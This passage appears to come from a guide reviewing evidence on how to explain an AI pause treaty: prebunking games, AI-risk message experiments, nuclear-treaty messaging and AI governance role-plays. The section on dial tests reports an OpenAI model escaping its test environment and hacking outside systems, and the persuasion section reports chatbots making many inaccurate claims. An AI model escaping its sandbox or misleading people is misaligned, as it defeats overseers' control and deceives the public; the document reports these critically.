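That is a large improvement, but the exercise, rather than the game, may have caused it. The team didn't test the exercise without a game, and people played the two versions at different times instead of being randomly assigned. The measured improvement also depends on the scoring method. In the largest *Bad News* experiment, the version with feedback improved discernment by 0.30 standard deviations when the team subtracted ratings of false items from ratings of true ones. When the team used the area under the curve, the improvement was only 0.06.

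Two analyses that pooled many experiments have since reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), including van der Linden, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious. A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that this kind of training made people more suspicious without improving their discrimination. It also found that paying people improved discrimination, so a researcher who rewards correct answers should offer both groups the same reward.

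In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says that the 33 experiments moved him back toward thinking the training works. But they all come from the developers' extended research group, and he warns that they may share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognize. If they do, the 33 experiments would be little better as evidence than one. He doesn't claim to know of any such flaw.

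The dispute is still open. The developers have added the feedback exercise to *Bad News*, *Harmony Square* and *Go Viral!*, so a result for an old version may not apply to the new one. The early studies showed that players trusted fake news less, which was not enough to show that they could recognize it.

A talk about a treaty could fail in the same way. If a supporter trains an audience to spot misleading attacks on the MIRI draft, listeners may learn to reject every criticism, including the true one that owners would have to switch off chips that inspectors can't check.

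### A checklist for a claimed result

Suppose a group announces, "Our game doubled understanding of the pause treaty." A reader can ask:

1. What did the group measure? A question about fear or support doesn't test understanding.
2. Doubled from what? A rise from 5% to 10% is also a doubling.
3. Did anyone not play, and did chance decide who?
4. Did a comparison group read the same facts in a plain text? If not, the result may come from the facts and not from the game.
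5. How many people started, how many finished, and did more of them leave one group?
6. Had the players volunteered because they already cared about AI?
7. Did the test include false statements as well as true ones, and did the group report how often people accepted each?
8. Did the statements include some that supporters would dislike and some that opponents would?
9. If the group used different questions before and after, did half the players get them in the opposite order?
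10. How long after the game did the last test take place?
11. Did the group publish its main outcome and sample size before collecting answers?
12. Has anyone who didn't design the game repeated the result?

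## Choosing a text, video or talk: what the experiments show

Someone who wants to explain a pause treaty must choose between an article, a video and a talk, and decide whether to start with extinction or a more familiar concern, such as jobs. Researchers and campaigners have been testing messages about AI risk since late 2022. People usually report more worry about AI right after reading or watching one, and in two studies more people also supported a six-month pause afterward. But none of the studies appears to have tested whether people understood a treaty.

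### How much worry a message adds

The people Kestin and Soares surveyed at a Harvard event in March 2026 heard a 13-minute talk, 35 minutes of conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterward.

The change was smaller than these figures suggest. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

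People who said they already knew the subject well changed least:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to change the views of newcomers. This is plausible because someone who has already heard an argument has less to learn from hearing it again. But the audience included few newcomers, and only one person had heard nothing about the subject. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people surprised by the talk may have rated their earlier knowledge lower. The fall among experts is based on two people and could easily be chance.

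The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that these people really changed their minds. But a good speaker can make listeners more worried and more confident whether or not he is right, and the study had no control group.

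The Existential Risk Observatory tested ordinary news coverage on paid survey takers. In its first study, 500 Americans and Dutch people read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That is about the same rise in percentage points as at Harvard, but from a much lower starting estimate. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of people added AI to their list of the most likely causes of extinction or moved it up the list.

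The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with seven items and 350 Americans, 50 for each item. An item from The Economist had the most effect, moving AI up the list for 52% of people, while two from Fox News did so for about 30%. The Observatory suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, but only 55% to 62% trusted Fox News.

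Its other results fit this explanation less well. The Fox News video raised the average extinction estimate by about 8 points, as much as The Economist did, while one of two articles in Time raised it by only about 4. The items also differed in length, speaker and argument, any of which could explain the gaps. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same article under different logos.

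These studies give a speaker no strong reason to prefer video to text. In the first, videos worked somewhat better than articles, but in the second, the largest rise in extinction estimates, 11 points, followed a Time essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Longer items tended to do better, especially among articles, but the Observatory wanted more data before drawing a firm conclusion.

Its participants also did not represent the country as a whole. One reader of the Observatory's posts warned that people on Prolific, the website it used, are quite liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

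### Asking people whether a text changed them

A simpler method is to show people a text and then ask whether it changed their minds. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study that did this with 100 Americans. After reading a short text, 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. They spent about three minutes on the survey, including the reading.

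The answer options favored this outcome. People could choose "less concerned", "no change", or one of three degrees of "more concerned", so if everyone had clicked at random, 60% would have reported more concern and 20% less concern. The actual 79% is higher, and Wilson's readers were probably not clicking at random, but the list also strongly hinted at the answer he expected. A fair list would have had as many degrees of "less" as of "more".

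Of the 100 participants, 80 came from Prolific and 20 were Wilson's friends and relatives. He thanks his friends and family for putting up with months of his talk about AI risk. The study had no control group and didn't measure concern before the reading, so it relies entirely on participants' own judgment of how much they had changed.

Wilson assigned four texts to readers at random, so the texts can be compared fairly. One listed experts' worries, one explained how an AI might take its goals too literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story about people gradually losing control. The story scored highest and the text on literal goals lowest, but each text had only 25 readers, so chance could explain the differences.

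He also misreads one of his own statistics. He reports an effect size (Cohen's *f*) of 0.228 as proof that the texts moderately increased concern. Cohen's *f* measures how much the four texts differed in their effect, so it would have been zero if all four had doubled everyone's concern.

The pilot cost $125.71 and was useful for trying out the texts. Wilson went too far in calling it a definitive finding that such texts raise concern.

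### From worry to support for a pause

In April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the Existential Risk Observatory also asked Americans about the pause the letter proposed. It reports 300 participants, 50 per survey, but lists seven items, which would make 350. The share who said AI companies should stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the US government to impose the halt if companies didn't act rose from 22% to 35%.

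Many others answered "maybe". Counting them together with the supporters gives 73% after the articles and videos, and the Observatory concludes that a majority thought development should be halted or considered for a pause. But nearly half of that 73% were undecided, so a campaigner who says "73% support a pause" overstates support.

Support was highest, at 54%, after items from CNN and CNBC in which the scientists Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus argued for pausing AI. Yudkowsky's essay, which called for shutting AI down, raised estimates of extinction risk more but produced less support for the six-month pause. Support fell after Fox News coverage that did not focus on a pause. Each comparison rests on about 50 people, and some groups may have been more favorable from the start. Still, the results suggest that a speaker who wants people to consider a particular policy has to describe it,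 because fear of AI may not be enough.

The Observatory also asked how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause, from 0 to 10. The average rose by 1.5 points after Yudkowsky's essay and the CNN item. This scale measures interest in voting, whichever way people would vote, so someone determined to vote against the pause would also have answered 10.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Companies have trained many models stronger than GPT-4 since then, so the pause the question described is no longer possible. The Observatory has continued to measure how many people name AI as a likely cause of extinction. Others have since run experiments with control groups, which its early studies lacked.

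Roniger ran one of these experiments for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read no article about AI risk. The other three each read a different article explaining that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The first article described only the dangers, the second emphasized promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

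The fearful article raised perceived risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low. But people found this article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear.

It also raised support for a six-month pause the most. Before asking about the pause, Roniger gave everyone a short overview of different opinions on it, so people had at least seen that the idea was controversial. Readers who reported feeling afraid were more likely to support the pause. Those who reported feeling hopeful were less likely to, perhaps because they thought researchers already had the problem under control.

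The order was different for regulation. All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would approve AI systems much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, and support was highest after the hopeful article. Roniger's analysis suggests that readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work. However, the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance, so the idea that hope works best for regulation is a guess that needs another study. With about 300 people per group, she could also have missed a modest real difference.

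Her results have other limits. She wrote only one article for each mood, so something else about the articles may have produced the differences. She assigned the articles at random but couldn't assign the feelings, and people who already favored a pause may have been quicker to feel afraid. She didn't retest anyone weeks later. She also asks readers to be cautious because she tested too many things without firm predictions.

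Describing a treaty completely matters more than choosing between fear and hope. The MIRI draft includes both a warning of extinction and a plan for preventing it. A speaker who leaves out the plan may win more support for a pause, but from people who don't know what the pause would involve.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of prominent warnings have failed to get the public politically involved and that messages about jobs and children would work better.

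They give three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they avoid or dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. And people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, such as a child becoming attached to a chatbot, than with an unprecedented event involving a superintelligence, which few people can imagine.

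They cite internet searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after famous scientists and executives signed public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

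Because the method forces people to choose, they can't call every message excellent. But it measures only how messages rank against each other. Suppose a message about jobs would raise support for a treaty by 12 points and a message about extinction would raise it by 10. Nearly everyone might pick the first as more compelling, and the second would rank far lower despite working almost as well. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw no messages, so they can't say how much any message changed people's minds.

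The other experiments contradict part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, that warnings of extinction usually make people defensive. If they did, many participants should have become less worried. At Harvard only 6 of 89 people lowered their estimates, and Roniger's most frightening article sharply reduced the number who dismissed the danger. But people in experiments have agreed to read to the end. At home they can stop reading, and Trippenbach and colleagues could be right that most would. Their survey also supports the worry about attention, since people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

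Tests in the summer of 2026 suggest a compromise. Engagious, a research firm, played scripts to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the best order was to begin with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describe a recent incident, then possible catastrophes, and finish with specific rules.

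The incident made the difference. In July, the first script backed its warnings of catastrophe with quotes from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the quotes with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the danger, which participants had earlier seen as conjecture, now seemed real to them.

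But the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time. The new script admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been ineffective, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The firm published neither scores nor the number of participants. The finding is useful advice for a first draft of a talk, but it doesn't show how much the incident alone contributed.

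Another reason for caution about opening with jobs is that a limit on training would leave companies free to replace workers with existing models. If a speaker describes layoffs for ten minutes and then proposes the MIRI draft, the audience will reasonably assume that the draft is designed to prevent layoffs. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will also create political demand for measures against larger risks. Whether this would happen is a political dispute, but a speaker can prevent the misconception about layoffs by saying which of the problems the treaty would address.

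### From support to action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the strongest test so far of whether messages about jobs make people act. In late 2024, after publishing their plan, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They used three invented political statements about AI and automation: one optimistic about the economy, one pessimistic and one balanced. A control group read none.

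The pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers from AI, raised support for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Political messages about jobs can therefore change what people want from governments.

The statements did not bring more people into politics. Battiston and colleagues offered everyone a choice of real petitions on Change.org and found that, overall, the statements made people less willing to sign. Readers of the optimistic and balanced statements were about 3 points less willing than others. This is evidence that talking about jobs is not enough to build a movement, although the statements were invented speeches about the whole economy, and a story about one person's layoff might work better. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed a related problem in their focus groups,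 where people cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The petitions also show that people's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they do. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. This is a reason for caution about Roniger's study too, where people who had read the fearful or hopeful article said they were more likely to look for information about AI risk or discuss it in the next six months. She had no way to find out whether they did.

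Nadel's proposed experiment would also count signatures. It would divide about 1,600 people in the United States and Britain among eight versions of the survey, or at most 200 per version. Detecting a rise in support from 40% to 50% requires about twice that many people per version. As of early December 2025, the project had raised none of its $25,000 minimum.

### What the studies asked about a treaty

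The questions closest to a pause treaty were mostly about a short pause or national regulation:

| Study | People | Comparison | What it mainly measured | Closest question to a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Before and after | Estimated risk | Whether reducing extinction risk should be a global priority |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 300 or 350 | Before and after | Awareness, concern and support | A six-month pause |
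| Roniger | 1,200 | Random control group | Perceived risk and support | A six-month pause |
| Wilson | 100 | Four texts, no control group | Self-reported change | Federal regulation |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Messages ranked against each other | Most compelling message | None |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 | Random control group | Policy preferences and petitions | Government intervention on AI and jobs |
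| Engagious | Not published | Two rounds with different scripts | Reactions while listening | A binding international agreement |

Only Engagious reports views on an international agreement. Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of them supported a binding agreement. This fits the distinction between stopping together and stopping alone, but "most of them" might mean four people in a focus group. Engagious also doesn't say what the agreement would require, so the men may have had very different agreements in mind.

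Participants in these studies didn't have to say what a treaty would forbid, who would inspect the chips, or how the pause would end, so the results can't show whether a message helps people understand a treaty.

### More persuasive and less accurate

Many people now use chatbots to write talks and articles or to answer questions from the public. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that this carries a risk in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). They had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

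The best strategy was to give people facts and evidence. Models told to do this changed opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point.

But the models that made more factual claims also got a larger share of them wrong. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Multiplying these averages gives roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

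The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, making more inaccurate claims didn't increase persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. A writer could therefore probably keep a chatbot's correct facts, delete its errors, and lose little persuasiveness. But checking every claim against the treaty's text takes time, and nobody can do it in a live conversation before the listener hears the answer.

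Conversation was more persuasive than reading. A 200-word message from GPT-4o changed opinions by about 6 points, and a conversation with it added about 3 more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained. None of the AI risk experiments in the table has a reported follow-up that late, so their effects may also have shrunk by more than half.

The same numbers may not apply to a talk given by a person, and the participants discussed British political issues, not an AI treaty. For a human speaker, the result supports leaving plenty of time for questions, if the speaker is willing to answer some of them with "I don't know."

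### When opponents answer

Most of these experiments tested one side of an argument, but in real debates opponents reply. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, studied how replies can affect support for an existing treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, negotiated in 2017, bans the possession of nuclear weapons. Most Americans favor nuclear disarmament, but their government has tried to discredit the treaty.

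Herzog and colleagues tested four messages against it on 1,219 Americans. Three repeated the government's arguments: that the United States needs nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers, that the ban is weakly enforced and verified, and that it undermines the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fourth was about a social group's opposition. All four lowered support for joining. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, confirmed the main result, and calculated the effects on men and women separately:

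| Message | Change in support, everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement and verification | −19.1 points | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| National security | −17.0 points | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| Opposition from a social group | −10.4 points | −4.2 | −17.6 |
| Harm to the older treaty | −8.4 points | +2.9 | −20.0 |

Without any message, 58% of men and 72% of women supported joining. Arguments about enforcement and security reduced support from a majority to nearly an even split. Daarstad and colleagues emphasize that men became more supportive after the message about the older treaty, but that rise is small enough to be due to chance.

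The messages hardly changed what people thought of nuclear weapons themselves. People could turn against the treaty while still disliking the weapons. The same could happen with AI. A talk might convince people that superintelligence is dangerous, but a single remark the next day that China would cheat might end their support for a pause treaty.

Weak verification is a serious objection to any arms agreement, and someone who hears it for the first time may have good reason to change their mind. Participants got the objection without a reply, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged a full debate.

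It does suggest that a speaker should cover enforcement first, because that objection reduced support for the nuclear treaty the most and people also raise it against a pause. A speaker explaining the MIRI draft could say, "Inspectors would check the chips, but the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. They would have to rely on their intelligence services to catch each other cheating." Some listeners may stop supporting the treaty when they hear this, but they will have heard about the weakness from someone who also described the inspections.

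## Using games and simulations: how they work and what they have been shown to do

Most experiments on messages about AI asked people to read, watch or listen. In a game about a pause treaty, players decide whether to let foreign inspectors into a data center, and perhaps whether to hide a data center from them. Designers hope people learn more from making such decisions than from reading about them. Several AI games exist, from four-hour role-plays to free browser games, but hardly anyone has measured what players learn.

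### A turn of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a facilitator-led role-play, or tabletop exercise, about a race to build very advanced AI. It grew out of role-plays that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, think tanks and elsewhere have played it, according to a Google DeepMind article reposted by The Living Library.

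Players usually form four teams representing the American government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games, most with 8 to 12 players. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

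Each turn covers about two years:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI projects its researchers will work on. It doesn't know what the others have chosen, and it can keep its own choices secret. An action can be almost anything, such as blockading Taiwan, bribing a rival's employees or paying for safety research.
3. The facilitator decides what succeeds, often by rolling dice. A team's budget and its political, military and cyber strength affect its chances. In an early version, which Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe, teams rolled one die for each unit of research talent they put into a project.
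4. The facilitator describes how the world has changed. New AI products often cause problems, such as unemployment, that make the world less stable.

Teams can negotiate a treaty, but they often start too late, and those that race until the last turn before seeking a deal usually fail. If teams do sign a treaty, the facilitator can ask each one in secret whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder if the players put a lot of effort into verification. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow AI down or develop it jointly, and in those games teams often cheated. For example, a team playing Microsoft might sign a treaty against research that makes AI more capable and then do the research in secret.

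Even when everyone complies, the facilitator typically rolls a die at the end to determine whether the most advanced AI is safe, and humanity loses if it isn't.

RAND, an American research organization, runs a similar series of exercises called *Day After AGI*. According to RAND, participants act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

### Two browser games

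In *The Choice Before Us*, a single player runs a small AI company. Nick says in *A browser game about AI safety* that he made the game after seeing a Future of Life Institute contest, and that it is for people who don't know much about alignment.

The player builds up the company until a rival appears. A player who builds too slowly loses resources to the rival, while one who builds too fast without working on alignment causes a disaster for everyone. Late in the game, the player can support or oppose a safety framework. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and get shut down. The player still has to keep going, because the world has come to depend on the company's medicines and materials. The player wins by building "Tool AI", which is limited in scope and helps people without replacing them.

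In Stennett's *AI Governance Strategy Builder*, the player first picks a worldview, such as one named after Eliezer Yudkowsky or one named after the much more optimistic Yann LeCun. The player then chooses a starting level of resources, an overall strategy (one option is a global moratorium), and a set of institutions, laws and technical controls. The player faces no rival and follows no story.

The program adds bonuses for policies that work well together and penalties for policies that clash. It then plays out the same choices many times with different random numbers (a Monte Carlo simulation) and counts how often humanity survives.

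### One decision for the reader

The simplest kind of simulation is a vignette, a short story that gives the reader a role and asks for a decision. In 2025 a researcher tested one on 42 people from the Telegram channel of an online community that often discusses AI risk. About half of them read that they were president of the United States and that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. In the story, China planned to give the AI control of its military within days or weeks, and seemed to be hiding its intentions. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and the reader had to decide whether to authorize it.

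In that group, 38% said yes. Then everyone, including the people who hadn't read the story, estimated the chance that the United States and China would cooperate in various ways in the next 100 years:

| Form of cooperation | No story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Inspections of each other's AI laboratories and data centers | 23% | 28% |
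| A robust mutual pause | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

The rise in the estimate for a pause could easily be due to chance. If individual estimates typically differed from the average by 20 points, two groups of 21 would differ by six points or more about a third of the time even if the story had no effect. All four estimates rose, and a combined test gave a 4% probability of results like these by chance. But people who are optimistic about one kind of cooperation are probably optimistic about the others, so the four rises are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

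Readers were also making forecasts, so the figures don't measure whether they wanted a pause or knew what one would require. The control group read nothing, so it is unclear whether playing the president mattered or whether a news report about the same crisis would have had the same effect.

### How the rules determine the ending

With the pessimistic worldview, the policies Stennett chose as a demonstration gave humanity a 0% chance of success. That result follows from a formula somebody wrote, and running the formula thousands of times doesn't test whether it is right. A player might still take the result as evidence that those policies don't work.

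Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose humanity survives if its score is above zero. A pessimistic world starts at −60, the best policies add 50 points, and luck adds or subtracts up to 5. The best possible score is then:

−60 + 50 + 5 = −5

Everyone dies in every trial, whatever the player does. If an optimistic world starts at +60, the worst score without any policies is 55, so everyone survives. In both worlds, the choice of worldview alone determines the result.

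The rules of *Intelligence Rising* have a similar effect, although the dice and the players' freedom make it harder to see. The designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most games companies moved faster than governments could regulate them. Players could have avoided this, so the result partly reflects their choices, but the rules made it likely. Axios goes too far in writing that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, because a game that starts with a race can show what a race might look like but not that a real one will end that way.

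The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. By 2024 the designers considered the game's pace surprisingly accurate. This supports the assumption, but players who left expecting rapid progress had still based that expectation on a rule of the game rather than on evidence.

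Sometimes the assumptions in a game come from its players. The facilitators found that games tended to end badly after the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The players decided how each president behaved, and most were young, well educated and from Europe or North America. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. So the finding may reflect these players' views of Republicans more than how a Republican president would act.

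*The Choice Before Us* is based on a more hopeful assumption, that a rival who breaks the safety framework will probably get caught. Whether violators would be caught is one of the main things people dispute about a pause treaty. Nick says openly that his game is not a simulation and that he changed some things to make it more fun.

### Showing players the assumptions

A designer can't avoid making assumptions, but can tell players what they are and let players change them.

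| Game | What the rules assume | How players could test it |
|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | AI advances quickly | Replay a turn with AI advancing half as fast |
| *The Choice Before Us* | A rival who cheats will probably get caught | Set the chance of getting caught before starting |
| *AI Governance Strategy Builder* | The chosen worldview is correct | See the same policies scored under every worldview |
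| The president vignette | China is hiding its plans | Read a version in which China asks for talks |

Avin and colleagues already do part of this. They tell players about the fast timeline in every debrief, the discussion after the game. They also reveal what each team did in secret and ask players which of the facilitator's decisions they disagreed with. It would help to mention the timeline at the start too, because by the debrief players have already spent hours in a world where it is true.

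A reader of Stennett's post pointed out that the choice of starting resources also sets the difficulty, although it looked like an ordinary part of the game. Stennett then labeled the choice more clearly and released the code under a license that lets anyone change it. But few players will read the code, so the most important numbers should be on the screen, next to a button for changing them.

A game about the treaty should let players change forecasts but not facts. For example, players could adjust the chance that China would cheat, but not whether the MIRI draft has an expiry date, because its text has none. If both have sliders, players may think that the treaty's contents are a matter of opinion. This distinction teaches players to tell a misconception about the treaty from a disagreement about what would happen.

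Replaying the same treaty with a different danger is especially useful. Players who see their own treaty fail against terrorism or unemployment may remember its limits better than people who read about them in a table, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### What researchers have measured

No controlled study of an AI governance game or tabletop exercise appears to have been published by December 2026, although a little-known one may exist. The main evidence on *Intelligence Rising* is what three facilitators remembered about the 43 games, only 17 of which they had filled in forms about. A colleague who hadn't run any of the games led them through a structured discussion of the patterns they had seen recur.

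Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this method. The facilitators had helped design the game, decided which actions succeeded, compared notes over the years, and helped write the paper. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI or were training to, so the results may not apply to an ordinary audience.

The facilitators had the impression that a game can greatly change players' beliefs. Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first turns, and usually about catastrophe later. But AI becomes more powerful in every game, so players had to deal with larger dangers whether or not they believed in them. Learning what they believed afterward would require asking them. In 2024 the team announced a separate study that would do so with surveys and interviews, but it doesn't seem to have been published yet.

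The paper also reports that games often ended better when players paused AI development before it reached human level. A campaigner shouldn't cite this as evidence that a pause would work, because the facilitators and their dice rolls determined what happened after the pause. The facilitators also concede that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

The games also don't prove that real leaders would refuse to stop. In almost every game, facilitators gave players the option of delaying the most advanced AI, and immediate safety concerns never led a team to do so. But players faced this choice near the end of the game, when they had little reason to protect the future, and no real people would die from a bad dice roll.

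Role-play may still help people predict what governments will do. Avin and colleagues cite research on real conflicts in which people who acted out the roles predicted the actual decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. This finding gives officials a reason to rehearse a negotiation, but it doesn't show that players learn what a treaty says.

Researchers have measured understanding before and after at least one other AI game. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!"* (2025) describes hour-long sessions of a party game about how AI image generators behave, with 30 players in groups of three. The researchers scored each answer as accurate (1), no clear understanding (0) or flawed (−1). This is a good way to score a treaty game because it separates people who believe something false from people who don't know. But the study had no group that learned the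 same things without playing.

Comparing games with text is important because players can overestimate how much they have learned. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (2026), a review, includes a study of 71 German and Swiss adults who either played *Bad News* or read an informational text. The players felt they had learned more, but the two groups' knowledge gains did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it still shows why an organizer shouldn't rely on a feedback form that asks, "Did you learn a lot?"

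*The As-If Machine* (2026) suggests that an interactive simulation can change opinions more than a vignette can. Participants worked with an AI to build a personal simulation of what a distant policy risk would mean for them, and researchers compared its effect with that of an ordinary vignette and a placebo. On protecting satellites from cyberattacks, the simulation changed attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than the vignette did. On science funding, it changed them by only 0.16 more than the vignette, and its difference from the placebo could have been due to chance.

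The researchers suggest that people may already have had firmer opinions about science funding than about satellites. In the control group, political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in views on funding as in views on satellites. If they are right, a simulation could also have a large effect on opinions about a pause treaty, since few people have thought about its terms. This is another reason to get the simulation's facts right, because players who know little about the treaty will be less likely to notice a mistake.

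### World Climate and Firebreaks

*World Climate*, a role-play of the United Nations climate negotiations, is the closest comparison that a large study has examined. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played it between August 2015 and May 2018. It takes two to three hours and suits groups of 8 to 50, according to Climate Interactive's *World Climate Simulation*.

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) describes a climate negotiation game. Players form six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed nations and other developing nations. The facilitator, playing a UN official, gives a short talk about climate change and asks them to keep warming well below 2 °C. The delegations then negotiate, and each decides when its emissions will stop growing, how fast they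 will then fall, what it will do about forests, and how much money it will give to a climate fund or request from it.

The facilitator enters the pledges into a computer model called C-ROADS, which shows the results in about a second. In the researchers' experience, the first round always falls short. The pledges often resemble those that countries made under the Paris Agreement and lead to about 3.3 °C of warming by 2100. The surprised players ask why, learn how carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and negotiate again.

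Rooney-Varga and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 participants in 39 sessions across eight countries, before and after they played. On average, people knew more about climate change afterward, felt more urgency and hope, and wanted to learn and do more. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained as much as other Americans. Motivation to fight climate change rose in 81% of participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018).

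This is better evidence than anyone has for an AI game. The sample was large, and the researchers questioned the players directly. Some sessions were required in courses unrelated to climate change, so not all players had chosen to take part.

But the study had no control group, so it can't show that playing caused the gains. Participants also heard a talk and read briefing notes, which might have taught them as much without the game. They knew what the organizers hoped for, and they reported only what they intended to do. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people's intentions were a poor guide to what they did.

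People whose sense of urgency rose also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge showed no such link. Rooney-Varga and colleagues take this as evidence that giving people more information is not enough to make them act. The result fits that view, but it could also arise if some participants wanted to please the organizers. They would report more urgency and more willingness to act, but politeness would not help them as much in answering knowledge questions correctly. The result suggests that players of a treaty game could leave eager to act without having learned what the treaty says.

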